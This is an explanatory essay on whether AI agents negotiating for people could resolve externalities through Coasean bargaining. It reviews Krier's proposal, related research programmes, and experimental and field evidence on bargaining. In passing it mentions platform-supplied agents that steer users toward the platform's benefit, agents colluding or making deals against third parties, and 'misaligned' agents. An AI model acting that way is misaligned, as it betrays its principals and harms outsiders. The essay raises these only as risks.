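# Can AI agents that negotiate for people settle externalities by bargaining?

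## What is the proposal, and what is it meant to fix?

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not agree to it. For example, smoke from a factory dirties the houses downwind, and a beekeeper's bees pollinate an orchard whose owner pays nothing. The factory owner has little reason to limit the smoke because other people bear the cost, so there tends to be too much of it. Beekeepers tend to keep too few bees because they aren't paid for the pollination. Economists use "internalizing" an external cost to mean making the person who causes it take it into account when deciding what to do.

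Governments usually address externalities with taxes and rules, but the people involved can also make a deal among themselves. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase explained how such deals could work and why they seldom happen. Finding everyone, negotiating with them and enforcing the agreement often costs more than the deal is worth. Since 2025 several writers have argued that AI agents will remove this obstacle. An AI agent here means an AI system that negotiates and makes deals for a person or organisation, called its principal. These writers argue that if every resident, driver and factory owner had one, bargaining could replace much of today's regulation.

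### Taxes and rules

Suppose a factory gains 100 a year from a process whose fumes harm a single resident next door by 60. The remedy economists associate with Arthur Pigou is a tax equal to the harm. This factory would pay the 60 and keep emitting, because the process is worth 100 to it, while a factory that gained only 40 would stop. The great attraction of the tax is that the tax office doesn't need to know what the process is worth to either factory, but it does need to know that the harm is 60. In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) see weaknesses in both Pigou's approach and Coase's, since the first requires precise knowledge of the harm and the second requires bargaining without friction.

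A government needs less information to set direct rules, such as banning the process, requiring a filter, or keeping factories out of residential districts. These rules are easy to understand and an inspector can check compliance, but they apply to all factories alike, even when the costs and harms differ. Banning these fumes would spare the resident a loss of 60 and cost the factory 100.

### Coase's argument

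Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought that these remedies often did more harm than good. Restraining the factory to protect its neighbors harms the factory, so he saw the task as avoiding the more serious harm. His best-known illustration is an English lawsuit, Sturges v. Bridgman, which the teaching selection *Ronald Coase (1910-2013)* reprints. A London confectioner had been using mortars and pestles for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against his kitchen. The noise kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, so he sued and won. Coase pointed out that the judgment decided who had the right, but not whether the machinery would run. If the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could buy the doctor's permission. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have offered to pay him to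 stop.

The default right determines what each party may do if they make no deal. Suppose the resident holds it, so the factory can't emit fumes without her consent. The least she would take to give up her right, her minimum acceptable payment, is 60, and the most the factory would give to obtain it, its maximum willingness to pay, is 100. Any payment between 60 and 100 leaves both of them better off, so they make a deal and the factory emits. The deal creates a surplus, or total gain, of 40. How they divide it depends, as Coase said of a similar case, on their shrewdness as bargainers.

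If the factory instead has the right to emit, the resident would pay up to 60 to stop the fumes, but the factory would want at least 100. They make no deal, so the factory emits and the resident bears the harm of 60 without compensation.

The table measures each arrangement against a year without fumes and assumes a price of 80 where the resident sells.

| Arrangement | Fumes | Factory | Resident | Government | Total |
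|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident holds the right and sells for 80 | yes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Factory holds the right | yes | 100 | −60 | 0 | 40 |
| Tax of 60 | yes | 40 | −60 | 60 | 40 |
| Ban without exceptions | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fumes continue no matter who holds the right, and the total is the same. But the resident is 80 better off if she holds it. The tax helps her only if the government passes the money on to her.

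If the factory instead gains only 50 from the process, it cannot offer the resident the 60 she would want, so there are no fumes if she holds the right. If the factory holds the right, she can pay it between 50 and 60 to stop, and there are again no fumes.

Coase used the example of cattle that stray onto a neighbour's crops to explain why it should make no difference to the decision who holds the right. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six, at a dollar a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable for damage, he pays $3 for keeping the third steer. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he will keep it only if the extra meat is worth more than that $3 plus his other costs.

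George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem. Under the theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining is costless, private deals reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. An outcome is efficient here if no further deal would make someone better off and nobody worse off. This is a weak standard, and the second row of the table meets it. Coase did not intend to state a theorem. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) describes costless bargaining as a convenient fiction that Coase used to expose what he considered an equally fictional tradition descending from Pigou.

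Coase did not believe that bargaining was free. He called that "a very unrealistic assumption" and went on to examine what happens without it. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, telling them what is on offer, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Suppose these costs come to 50 for the factory and the resident. The surplus from a deal is only 40, so they don't bargain. If the resident holds the right, the process stops and a gain of 40 is lost. If the factory holds it, the process continues. The outcome now depends on who holds the right, as the judges in Sturges v. Bridgman had supposed.

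Coase then compared the alternatives to bargaining. One owner can buy all the affected land and decide by order how it is used, the government can regulate, or people can put up with the nuisance, which he thought would commonly be the cheapest course. He suspected that economists overrated regulation, but thought it particularly likely to help where smoke affects a great many people, because the cost of dealing is highest there. He wrote that only a detailed study of actual results could show where to draw the line between these arrangements. On this view, transaction costs largely determine where bargaining should give way to government, so a technology that cut them far enough would leave more to bargaining.

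### Krier's proposal

Seb Krier's 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is the fullest statement of the case that AI agents could make it practical to settle externalities by bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from a 1986 paper in which Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that externalities are the rule in real economies, since information is always imperfect and some markets are always missing. He resists the common conclusion that the state must therefore step in almost everywhere. He takes from Friedrich Hayek the point that planners lack the local knowledge on which good decisions depend, and from Elinor Ostrom the evidence that villages and fishing communities have governed shared resources by their own rules. He thinks transaction costs have kept the rest of society from doing the same.

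His remedy is a "personal advocate", an AI agent that works for one person and builds a detailed model of what that person wants through conversation, adjustment and continued learning. It would record, for example, that the person tolerates loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, would share a car if that added less than ten minutes to the commute, or would pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity at off-peak hours. No one could write a contract around such preferences today, but agents that exchange them instantly with millions of other agents perhaps could.

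Krier sets his advocate in a virtual agent economy, which Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues describe in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) as a layer of transactions between AI agents that runs faster than people can supervise. In their example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way on some of its user's wishes, and the other pays it for the concession. The first assistant can later spend that money on something its user cares about more. Krier applies the same idea to externalities.

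Krier's first example is a delivery truck. A family with an asthmatic child strongly wants to keep diesel fumes out of its street, and its agent and the neighbours' agents broadcast a price for entry. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and takes the cheaper option. If a woman in the street goes into labour and must get to hospital, the agents let her through free or pay others to clear the way. Krier would similarly let taxis pay to cut through his old London neighbourhood, where the council's restrictions on through traffic now keep them out.

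Suppose forty households would each want at least 5p to put up with the truck, or £2 together. If the detour costs the truck's owner £1.50, the truck goes round. If it costs £3, the owner pays the households and the truck drives through. Both results are efficient, and nobody at the town hall needs to know any of these numbers. But the households can charge a fee only because they hold the default right. On an ordinary public road, a driver may pass without paying anybody, so the households would have to raise the £1.50 among themselves to pay for the detour, even though each would enjoy the clean air whether or not it contributed.

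The second case is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood. At present the outcome depends on who has more influence with the planning authority. Krier again gives the right to the people who would suffer the harm, so the developer's agent looks for the price at which every homeowner would agree. The project goes ahead only if the site is worth that much to the developer. A homeowner might name an absurd sum, so Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club with rules that penalise inflated claims.

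Another example is a factory that proposes to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Krier observes that a polluter finds it easier to build next to a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if the true social cost is higher in the favela, because poor and scattered people have little bargaining power and cannot afford to organise. The residents' agents could immediately form a coalition and quote one price for all of them. This example matters because Coase expected regulation to do better than the market when smoke affects a large population. If agents cannot handle such cases, the proposal applies only to disputes between neighbours.

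Elsewhere in the essay, the party that bears the cost pays the party that causes it. A health insurer's agent offers its customer a lower premium in return for buying less sugar, whereas a government would tax sugar for everybody. Here the customer holds the right to eat what he likes. Krier would also have passengers' agents negotiate over nuts and masks on aeroplanes, so that an airline need not choose one rule for all its flights. He does not want money to decide everything, so for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood he proposes a second mode, in which agents negotiate with equal votes regardless of wealth. He does not say who chooses when the parties disagree about which mode to use, and his example of the developer seems to belong under both.

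Krier accepts that transaction costs will not vanish, since agents will still need computing power, privacy protection and setting up, but he expects a negotiation that now takes $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. He would use public money to provide basic agents for the poor. He also accepts that agents cannot decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, so somebody has to settle that beforehand. He would start with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics.

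Krier concedes more than he needed to when he writes that the final outcome can depend on who held the right at the start, even when bargaining is easy. He gives two reasons. A poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute simply because the farmer needs cash now. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would have paid to acquire it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. This concession abandons the Coase theorem's claim that the outcome is the same whoever starts with the right, but keeps its claim that the parties will reach an efficient outcome. Which efficient outcome they reach may depend on a political decision about rights that no agent can make for them.

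The state keeps other duties. If a delivery company agrees to the clean air fee and then refuses to pay, a court must make it pay, although Krier hopes that automatic escrow accounts and reputation systems will settle most cases before they reach court. He acknowledges that no outside power can hold a government to its own bargains. The state also remains responsible for preventing catastrophes, because a person who means to release a pathogen can't be bargained with. Krier's proposal is much more modest than abolishing regulation, and much easier to defend. It is a hybrid in which agents price diesel fumes, noise and blocked views, and public institutions do the rest.

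### Related proposals

Readers often meet Krier's essay alongside *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and three other economists. The chapter builds on a different work of Coase's, *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), so its thesis differs from Krier's despite the similar title. In that work, Coase asked why companies exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has costs, so giving an employee orders can be cheaper than negotiating a new deal for every task. Shahidi and colleagues reason that AI agents can learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, and that companies will therefore outsource some work they now do themselves and bring other work in-house.

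Most of their chapter concerns consumers. They expect agents to catch on first in markets such as housing and job search, where people already pay human agents or rely on large platforms. They distinguish an agent that a shopper brings along from a "bowling-shoe" agent that the platform lends out, which may steer its user toward what benefits the platform. They also hope agents will allow better ways of matching people with jobs. The matching algorithms they have in mind need every participant to rank all the options, which few people have the patience to do, but an agent could work out the ranking for them.

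Shahidi and colleagues treat externalities mainly as a nuisance that agents create. When sending an application with a tailored cover letter takes no effort, employers get more applications than they can handle. When agents crawl websites all day, the sites' owners pay for the traffic, and the internet company Cloudflare has begun to let them charge for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues see a "Pigouvian logic" in this, but a fee that the owner sets and keeps looks more like Krier's clean air fee than like a tax. They don't commit to a view on whether agents will leave people better off overall, which they call an empirical question. Krier can therefore draw on them for little more than the forecast that transaction costs will become low.

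The British research funding agency ARIA has adopted the idea as a programme. Its thesis, *Scaling Trust* (second version, February 2026), was written by Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco. Using Krier's truck example, it argues that nobody will draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution, so a street is either closed to vehicles or open to all of them, and that agents could replace both regimes with small payments. *Scaling Trust* divides the problem into three parts: agents must share their principals' preferences, be capable enough, and be able to deal with other agents that have competing aims and may be hostile. Obadia and Greco leave the first two to industry and work on the third, where they believe progress is possible even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

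The proposed methods are largely cryptographic. An agent might make a commitment that others can verify, or prove that it has deleted what it learned during a negotiation. The same revision dropped "AI Game Theory" from the core of the research agenda. That is a curious omission, because whether self-interested parties reach good deals once they can talk securely is a question of game theory. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million in funding, part of which will go to an Arena in the UK where AI agents run small businesses that trade with one another and sell to the public. ARIA expects to open it in early 2027.

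*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research group Forethought, describes tools that people could start building now. In its design for automated negotiation, each side confides in an AI delegate, and the delegates talk through a neutral mediator that can receive private information from both without passing it on. Cheap AI arbitration would settle disputes afterwards, and confidential monitoring would let the parties check on one another without exposing their secrets. Forethought is more open than Krier about the weak points. Its researchers concede that, by known impossibility theorems, a party will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator, and they warn that tools for making secret agreements would work equally well for people fixing prices or plotting coups.

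Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose AI agents that negotiate access, attribution and payment on behalf of the people who make creative works and the people or companies that use them. An author whose writing is used to train an AI system without payment is like the beekeeper, because others benefit from his work and he cannot charge them for it. By April 2026 there were about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million. But for an illustrator with a few hundred drawings, a lawyer's first letter might cost more than the licence would bring in. Agents could negotiate these smaller licences.

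In this case, however, the default right is in dispute. When Jurcys and Fenwick wrote, American courts were still considering whether training on copyrighted work counts as fair use. If it does, the AI company is in the same position as the factory in the second row of the table and owes the illustrator nothing. Jurcys and Fenwick also expect agents to misunderstand one another, come into conflict and collude, so they want legal rules, technical protocols and an oversight institution for the whole market.

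### Six premises

All these proposals rest on the argument that easier bargaining leads to better outcomes. For externalities, that argument depends on six premises, any one of which could be false even if the other five were true.

1. Agents know what their principals want. The clean air fee needs a figure for what a family would accept in return for letting diesel fumes near an asthmatic child, and the family may never have thought in such terms. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people cannot state their preferences fully and that an agent can misread what they do state. The economics blog Knowledge Problem adds that people often discover what they want only by seeing what they get.

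2. Agents make dealing nearly free. To be worth making, a deal over £0.02 of pollution has to cost less than £0.02 from start to finish, including the instructions to the agent and any later check on its work. The same blog argues that when agents lower some transaction costs, specifying and monitoring the task become the costs that bind.

3. Cheap dealing is enough for two parties to reach efficient deals. In the worked example the reader could see both the 60 and the 100. The factory does not know the 60 and the resident does not know the 100, and each has private information that it may pay to misstate. There may be other obstacles of this sort: *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) traces the failure of bargaining over job automation to the firms' incentives, which free negotiation would leave as they are.

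4. Groups can agree without holdouts. A holdout is a person whose consent is needed and who refuses or overcharges in order to get a larger share. Krier's developer needs the consent of every homeowner, and the coalition of 10,000 has to settle on one price before it can quote it to the factory.

5. Someone can measure the harms and enforce the deals. A truck passes a known house at a known time, and a camera can record it. Fumes that drift in from twenty factories and injure people thirty years later are another matter, and so is a company that agrees to pay and then cannot.

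6. The results are fair and safe enough to accept. An outcome can be efficient and leave the resident with a loss of 60 and no compensation. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants win better deals for their users, so the division of the surplus may come to depend on whose agent is stronger. And agents that can strike a bargain over fumes in a second can just as quickly strike one against the people who are not party to it.

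## When bargaining was cheap, did people reach efficient deals?

Since the early 1980s researchers have tested the Coase theorem on students, neighbours and farmers. When an experimenter brings students together, they nearly always reach the efficient deal. But who holds the right by default matters much more than Coase's argument implies, and outside the laboratory people often don't start bargaining.

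### Students in a room

In 1982, economist Elizabeth Hoffman and legal scholar Matthew Spitzer gave two students a chart on which each number stood for a pair of payments.

| Number | A receives | B receives | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

A coin flip made one student the "controller", who could choose a number that set both students' payoffs without the other's consent. If A wins the flip and the two don't talk, she picks 6, takes $11 and leaves B with nothing, much as a factory with the right to emit can ignore the resident next door. But number 1 gives A $4 and B $10, for a total of $14. If B pays A $8 to choose it, she ends up with $12 and he with $2. The experimenters handed out a form for recording such payments and paid the students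 accordingly.

McAdams (1998), a law professor who reviewed this line of research, reports that 23 of 24 pairs who could see the whole chart found the best joint outcome. So did 19 of 20 pairs in which each student saw only their own payments but could talk about them. Groups did much worse in only one arrangement, finding the best outcome in 9 of 15 cases. In that arrangement, three students, each seeing only their own payments, had to deal with two controllers, and the lower of the controllers' numbers counted.

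The 1982 experiment had no comparison group that could not bargain, so it could not show that bargaining caused the results. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee included such a group in 1985. None of 12 decisions reached the joint maximum when they forbade payments between the students, compared with 15 of 17 when they allowed payments.

A controller who can take $11 alone has no reason to accept less, yet more than half of the 114 bargains in the 1982 experiments ended within a dollar of an even split, which on the chart above gives A $7. Hoffman and Spitzer suspected that people don't think winning a coin flip gives someone much of a right, so in 1985 they let some students win the controller's position in a simple game and told them they had "earned" it. Near-even splits made up 32% of these students' bargains, compared with 61% among students who heard nothing about earning, and over 90%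 of the deals were still efficient. Harrison and McKee found that people also shared less when sharing cost them more. When they raised the surplus from $1 to $2, near-even splits fell from 9 of 15 to 1 of 9. An AI agent told to get the best price would presumably not share at all. The deal would still be efficient, but the holder of the default right would get more of the money.

Larger groups did no worse than pairs. Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), in *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, used the same design with three to twenty students. By McAdams's account, 93% of their 445 decisions were efficient, as were 98% of those in groups of ten and twenty. This is encouraging for Krier's coalition of residents, but twenty people in one room are very different from 10,000 in their homes. Experiments on land assembly, where a buyer needs many owners to sell, also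 give owners more opportunity to hold out.

Bargaining over dollars on a chart may differ from bargaining over a physical harm such as fumes. In 1987, Don Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer tested a harm that people could taste. Under one of the two options, B received $20 and A had to hold a very bitter liquid in their mouth for 20 seconds. In a separate bidding experiment, people valued avoiding the taste at $4 on average, so the efficient outcome was for A to taste it. A did so in all 22 cases when B was the controller. When A was the controller and could refuse, A accepted payment to taste it in 16 of 18 cases.

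Students did worse when they had more to settle. Stewart Schwab had them negotiate labour contracts covering wages, holidays, noise and the firm's right to move work elsewhere. Each side saw only its own scores. All 108 contracts contained the efficient noise clause, but only a third had the efficient number of holidays, and about 20% captured every available gain. Schwab paid nobody, although the result counted towards a grade, so the students may not have tried very hard. If the difficulty was working through so many combinations, an AI agent could help, provided that both sides told it what they value. They may have reasons not to, since a side can sometimes gain by misstating its private information.

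The legal starting point had little effect on efficiency in these experiments. Schwab's students agreed on the efficient clause on moving work about equally often whichever side the default favoured. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) tested whether bargainers need perfect property rights, and its results suggest that such rights have only a limited effect on efficiency.

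McAdams doubts that we can learn much about real neighbours from these experiments. The experimenters used money or grades to get people into a room and then invited them to bargain. A man who lives beside a noisy dog kennel may never think of offering the owner money, and if he does, the owner may pretend not to be interested in meeting. This is a fair criticism of the experiments as evidence about the world of 1998, but a much weaker criticism of Krier, because AI agents could find the parties, bring them together and suggest that they deal, as the experimenters did. The experiments may therefore be a better guide to a world with such agents than to the one they were meant to represent.

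But in most of these experiments, the experimenter also used the chart to tell the students exactly what each outcome was worth to them, which no agent can do.

### The price of giving something up

In the factory example, the resident would accept 60 to allow the fumes and would pay 60 to stop them. Under standard theory, the least a person would accept and the most they would pay should be nearly equal, unless the sum is large enough to change how rich they are. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested this with coffee mugs in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*.

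Experimenters gave mugs, which the campus shop sold for $6, to every other student in a Cornell class of 44. The other students could buy them. Everyone marked on a form the prices at which they would trade, and the experimenters worked out the market price. Since chance had decided who got a mug, the students who liked mugs most should have been spread evenly over both groups, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands in each round. In four rounds, the students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer would pay no more than $2.75.

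Before trading mugs, the same students had traded tokens using the same kind of form. Each token was worth a stated amount of cash, which differed from student to student. The experimenters expected 11 token trades a round and got 12, 11 and 10. Because the trading rules were the same, the expense or difficulty of trading cannot explain why so few mugs were traded. Over the first four experiments, trade in tokens reached 91% of the predicted volume, while trade in goods such as mugs, pens and binoculars reached 31%.

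Kahneman and colleagues tested whether owners asked for more because the free mug had made them slightly richer. They added a group of "choosers", who had no mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money. Choosers and owners faced the same choice, since each would go home with a mug or with cash. The median owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. The gap between owners and buyers therefore came mainly from reluctance to part with the mug, rather than reluctance to spend money.

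In the experiment closest to Coase's setting, pairs of students negotiated face to face with no time limit. One student in each of 35 pairs held a ticket worth $3 to its holder and $5 to the partner, and 29 pairs made the trade. The partner had earlier won a large bar of Swiss chocolate in a game, and the pair could bargain over that too. If owning the chocolate didn't change how much students valued it, they should have sold about 17 bars, but they sold seven.

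This is the endowment effect, which Krier mentions in passing. Its cause is still in dispute. In *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth notes that some critics want a subtler account than a general dislike of losses, but that few people who study behaviour closely expect ordinary people to treat money they turn down like money they spend. Companies are different. Kahneman and colleagues expect no effect for goods that the owner holds only to resell, and Farnsworth thinks that a corporation with a lot of money at stake cannot afford one. So the factory may well bargain as Coase described while the resident does not. Suppose she would pay only 25 to stop the fumes but would want 60 to allow them. A factory that gains 50 from the process would then have to stop if she held the right, but would carry on if the factory held it,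 even if negotiating cost nothing.

Buccafusco and Sprigman (2014), in *Who Deserves Those 4 Inches of Airplane Seat Space?*, measured the same effect in disputes between strangers over reclining airplane seats. Such disputes had recently forced three American flights to land early. In an online survey, Buccafusco and Sprigman asked people to imagine a six-hour flight from New York to Los Angeles. One version gave passengers the right to recline, so the person behind would have to pay them not to. The other gave the person behind the right to keep the seat in front upright. The dollar figures are averages.

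| Who holds the right | Passenger who wants to recline | Passenger behind | Pairs in which the right is sold | Pairs in which the seat goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recliner | wants $41 | would pay $18 | 21% | 79% |
| The passenger behind | would pay $12 | wants $39 | 28% | 28% |

The last column follows from the one before it, and under the Coase theorem its two figures would be the same. Yet the seat reclined in 79% of pairs under one rule and 28% under the other, even though people in the survey only had to name a price, without finding a partner or haggling. The airline's choice of rule therefore settles most of these disputes.

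Neither result is inefficient in the sense used here. No deal would please both average passengers, whichever of them holds the right. An AI agent that knew its principal perfectly would learn $41 under one rule and $12 under the other, and would reproduce that difference when it bargained. Its designer could instead have it use the $12 figure under both rules, but it would then sell the principal's right for $15 even though the principal says that is far too little. A chooser's valuation, as in the mug experiment, might be a fairer basis. Choosing between these valuations means deciding whose wishes count, and faster negotiation does not help with that.

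These were answers to a hypothetical question, and a second survey by Buccafusco and Sprigman shows how unreliable such figures are. They asked one group whether they would offer the person in front $8 not to recline, and another group whether they would accept. More than 68% of those in front would agree, some without taking the money, although people in the same position had wanted $41 on average in the first survey. Only about 23% of those behind would make the offer. Multiplying the two rates gives a deal in roughly 16% of pairs. When a drink or snack of the same price replaced the cash, 36% would offer it and 78% would accept, which gives a deal in about 28% of pairs. Buccafusco and Sprigman report 36% instead of 28%, apparently because they didn't account for refused offers.

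An AI agent would make a clear difference here, because most people would say yes but few will ask, and an agent can ask without anyone having to approach a stranger. But if the snack works better than cash because people dislike putting a price on ordinary courtesy, an agent that starts by offering money may put some of them off.

### Neighbours who did not bargain

In *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, Farnsworth (1999) asked the lawyers from twenty nuisance suits whether the parties had bargained after the ruling. In each suit, a court had clearly given the right to one side, and little seemed to prevent a sale. Economists expected deals to follow cases like Sturges v. Bridgman, but the parties had not struck a bargain in any of the twenty suits, and in most they had not even tried. The lawyers also thought that nobody would have bargained if the other side had won.

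*Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi* (Shmueli, 2015) summarises the reasons they gave. The neighbours were bitter, and many did not think of their rights as having a dollar value. Winners did not want to sell, and losers regarded paying as a "bribe" for something that should have been theirs. Bitterness raised the lowest price the winner would accept and lowered the highest price the loser would pay.

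Farnsworth acknowledges that the study covers only twenty cases and that the lawyers were guessing about what would have happened otherwise. The courts may each time have given the right to the side that valued it more, leaving nothing to trade. The main limit is that people who fight a neighbour all the way to judgment are not typical, and those who would rather bargain probably did so before anyone sued. One can also defend the theorem by counting hatred as a transaction cost, but the theorem is then little help in predicting when people will make deals.

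An AI agent would at least have spared the neighbours from talking to each other. Farnsworth considered a similar point about markets, which make dealing impersonal and so less painful, but answered that a market can help only people who want to bargain. The same is true of an AI agent. If its principal would rather lose money than see the neighbour get what he wants, an agent that faithfully represents the principal will also refuse to bargain.

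Hostility doesn't always stop people from bargaining. Shmueli describes Jewish wives whose husbands refuse to grant them a religious divorce, a refusal for which religious law gives them no remedy. Some wives sue for damages in a civil court, win, and give up the money in exchange for the divorce. These couples are at least as hostile as Farnsworth's neighbours. But the wife badly needs something that only her husband can give, and the court has already turned her claim into a sum of money, so neither has to take the insulting step of naming a price for a right.

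People can fail to bargain even when they have no quarrel. Farnsworth recounts an experiment in Illinois that offered unemployed workers $500 if they found a job and kept it for four months. For a second group, chosen at random, the employer would receive the $500. People were far more likely to claim the bonus when it went to the worker, even though whoever was due the bonus could offer it to the other. Ignorance of the programme may explain part of the difference, and an AI agent would solve that problem. It would not remove the other likely obstacle, that employers wonder what is wrong with an applicant who offers to pay for a job.

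The most instructive field study, *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986), examined Coase's own example of straying cattle through interviews with ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California. In most of the county, a rancher owed nothing if his cattle wandered onto unfenced land and did damage there. Since 1945 the county board had been able to "close the range" in a district, which made ranchers liable. It had done so dozens of times, each time changing the rule that Coase discussed.

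Coase's argument predicts that the fences will be the same under either rule, and they were, but because the neighbours mostly ignored the law, not because they bargained. Almost everyone held that an owner should keep his animals off other people's land, whatever the county map showed, and that the victim of an occasional stray should put up with it, telephone the owner and help to get the animal back. Ranchers fed other people's cattle for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100 a head, without charging the owners. Ellickson concludes that the law made no difference because transaction costs were high, whereas Coase's argument relies on their being low. Learning and enforcing the rules took more effort than the lost grass was worth. Of two lawyers in the county who raised livestock, one was wrong about whether he lived in open or closed range and the other did not know which areas were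 which.

Neighbours could do without the law because they dealt with one another all the time, over water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire brigade, and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. A farmer whom Ellickson calls Larry Brennan lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to a neighbour's cattle. The neighbour offered him some hay in return, but Brennan declined, partly because he blamed himself for stacking his hay in the open and partly because he preferred to have the man owe him a favour. An AI agent would have known the law and could have billed for every stray cow with almost no effort. Shasta County would probably have gained little from that, and the bills might have spoiled an arrangement that worked. But this neighbour was a rancher who cared little for his reputation, and gossip did not stop his cattle from straying. Agents have more to offer where people are like him, or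 where they are strangers, such as a delivery truck driver and the people on the street.

### Where people did make deals

The economist James Meade made the example of the unpaid beekeeper famous in 1952. Steven Cheung, in *The Fable of the Bees* (1973), went to the apple country of Washington State and found that orchard owners were paying beekeepers to bring in hives. Where the blossom gave plenty of honey, beekeepers instead paid for access to the fields. Some contracts were written and many were oral. Bees wander into neighbouring orchards, but growers had a custom that each should bring in about as many hives as his neighbours did.

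Bargaining was easy here because each side had to find only one partner and anyone could count the hives. An AI agent might have found a beekeeper sooner, but the trade already worked without one. Cheung's study is also a reason not to assume too quickly that people cannot settle an externality themselves.

Bargaining over pollution is harder, but people have reached deals. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) surveys cases and separates those in which the polluter pays from those in which the victim pays. Vittel, a bottled-water company in north-eastern France, was a victim that paid. In the 1980s, nitrates from farming threatened its springs, and it could not treat the water and still sell it as natural mineral water. *The Vittel Payments for Ecosystem Services* (Perrot-Maître, 2006) describes how the company persuaded the farmers above the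 springs to give up maize, compost their manure and keep fewer animals. In return, it offered long contracts, payments of about €200 a hectare each year for five years, and up to €150,000 per farm for new equipment. It also bought land and let farmers use it for free.

Unlike most victims of pollution, Vittel was a single buyer with a valuable brand to lose, and it faced only a few dozen farms. The arrangement still took about ten years. Much of that time went into finding out which farming methods would keep the water clean and winning the trust of farmers who suspected the company's motives. An AI agent could have drafted the contracts in an afternoon and quickly worked out what each farm stood to lose, but the field trials would still have taken several seasons.

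Ordinary transaction costs can have very long-lasting effects. In the early nineteenth century, the American state of Georgia gave away frontier land by lottery, after surveyors had divided it into square parcels whose size differed from one area to the next. If trading land had cost nothing, farmers would soon have bought, sold and combined parcels until each farm was the right size. In *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem in the Short- and Long-Run*, Bleakley and Ferrie found that farm size followed the original parcel size almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and that the effect disappeared only after about 150 years. They estimate that the mismatch between the original parcels and the right farm size lowered land values by a fifth in the late nineteenth century.

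The study is one of the few that estimate the cost of slow bargaining, though it concerns land parcels rather than an externality. It is also good evidence for Krier's argument. A program that could search land records, propose swaps among several neighbours and draw up the papers might have saved decades, but it could not have lent a farmer the money for the next parcel or moved a house that stood in the wrong place.

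A lack of cash also mattered in Punjab, where farmers burn rice stubble to clear their fields for wheat and the smoke drifts over much of northern India. In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues ran a randomised trial that offered farmers money not to burn. The researchers paid in place of the people downwind, so nobody had to organise millions of victims or negotiate a price. Under the standard contract, farmers received the money after an inspector confirmed that the field was unburnt, and satellite images showed no fall in burning. Other farmers received part of the same sum in advance and could keep it whether or not they burned. They had less to gain from complying, but they were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to comply than farmers on the standard contract, and burning fell.

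The researchers had suspected two obstacles: farmers may not trust a stranger to pay later, and they may not have the cash to clear the stubble by machine. Krier's automatic escrow account would address the distrust, because the farmer could see that the money was there. But it wouldn't help a farmer who needs the money in October to hire the machine, because escrow holds the payment until the work is done. The farmer's agent could ask for an advance, but the other side would then risk him taking it and burning the field anyway.

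### When the offer itself does harm

In each of these cases, money at worst failed to produce a deal, but in Switzerland an offer of money turned some people against a nuclear waste site they had been willing to accept. In 1993 the government was considering the village of Wolfenschiessen for the site. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a survey in which 50.8% of residents said they would vote to accept it. When the interviewers asked again, adding a yearly payment to every resident of between about $2,000 and $6,500, acceptance fell to 24.6%. They then raised the offer for those who had refused, and only one person switched to accepting.

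Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute this to a loss of public spirit. Many residents had seen the repository as a burden that somebody had to bear for the country, and the payment turned accepting it into a sale. The researchers also asked about risk and found no sign that the payment had made residents think the site was more dangerous, which could have been another explanation. Like the answers about airline seats, these came from a survey, although the residents of Wolfenschiessen knew they might soon have to make the decision.

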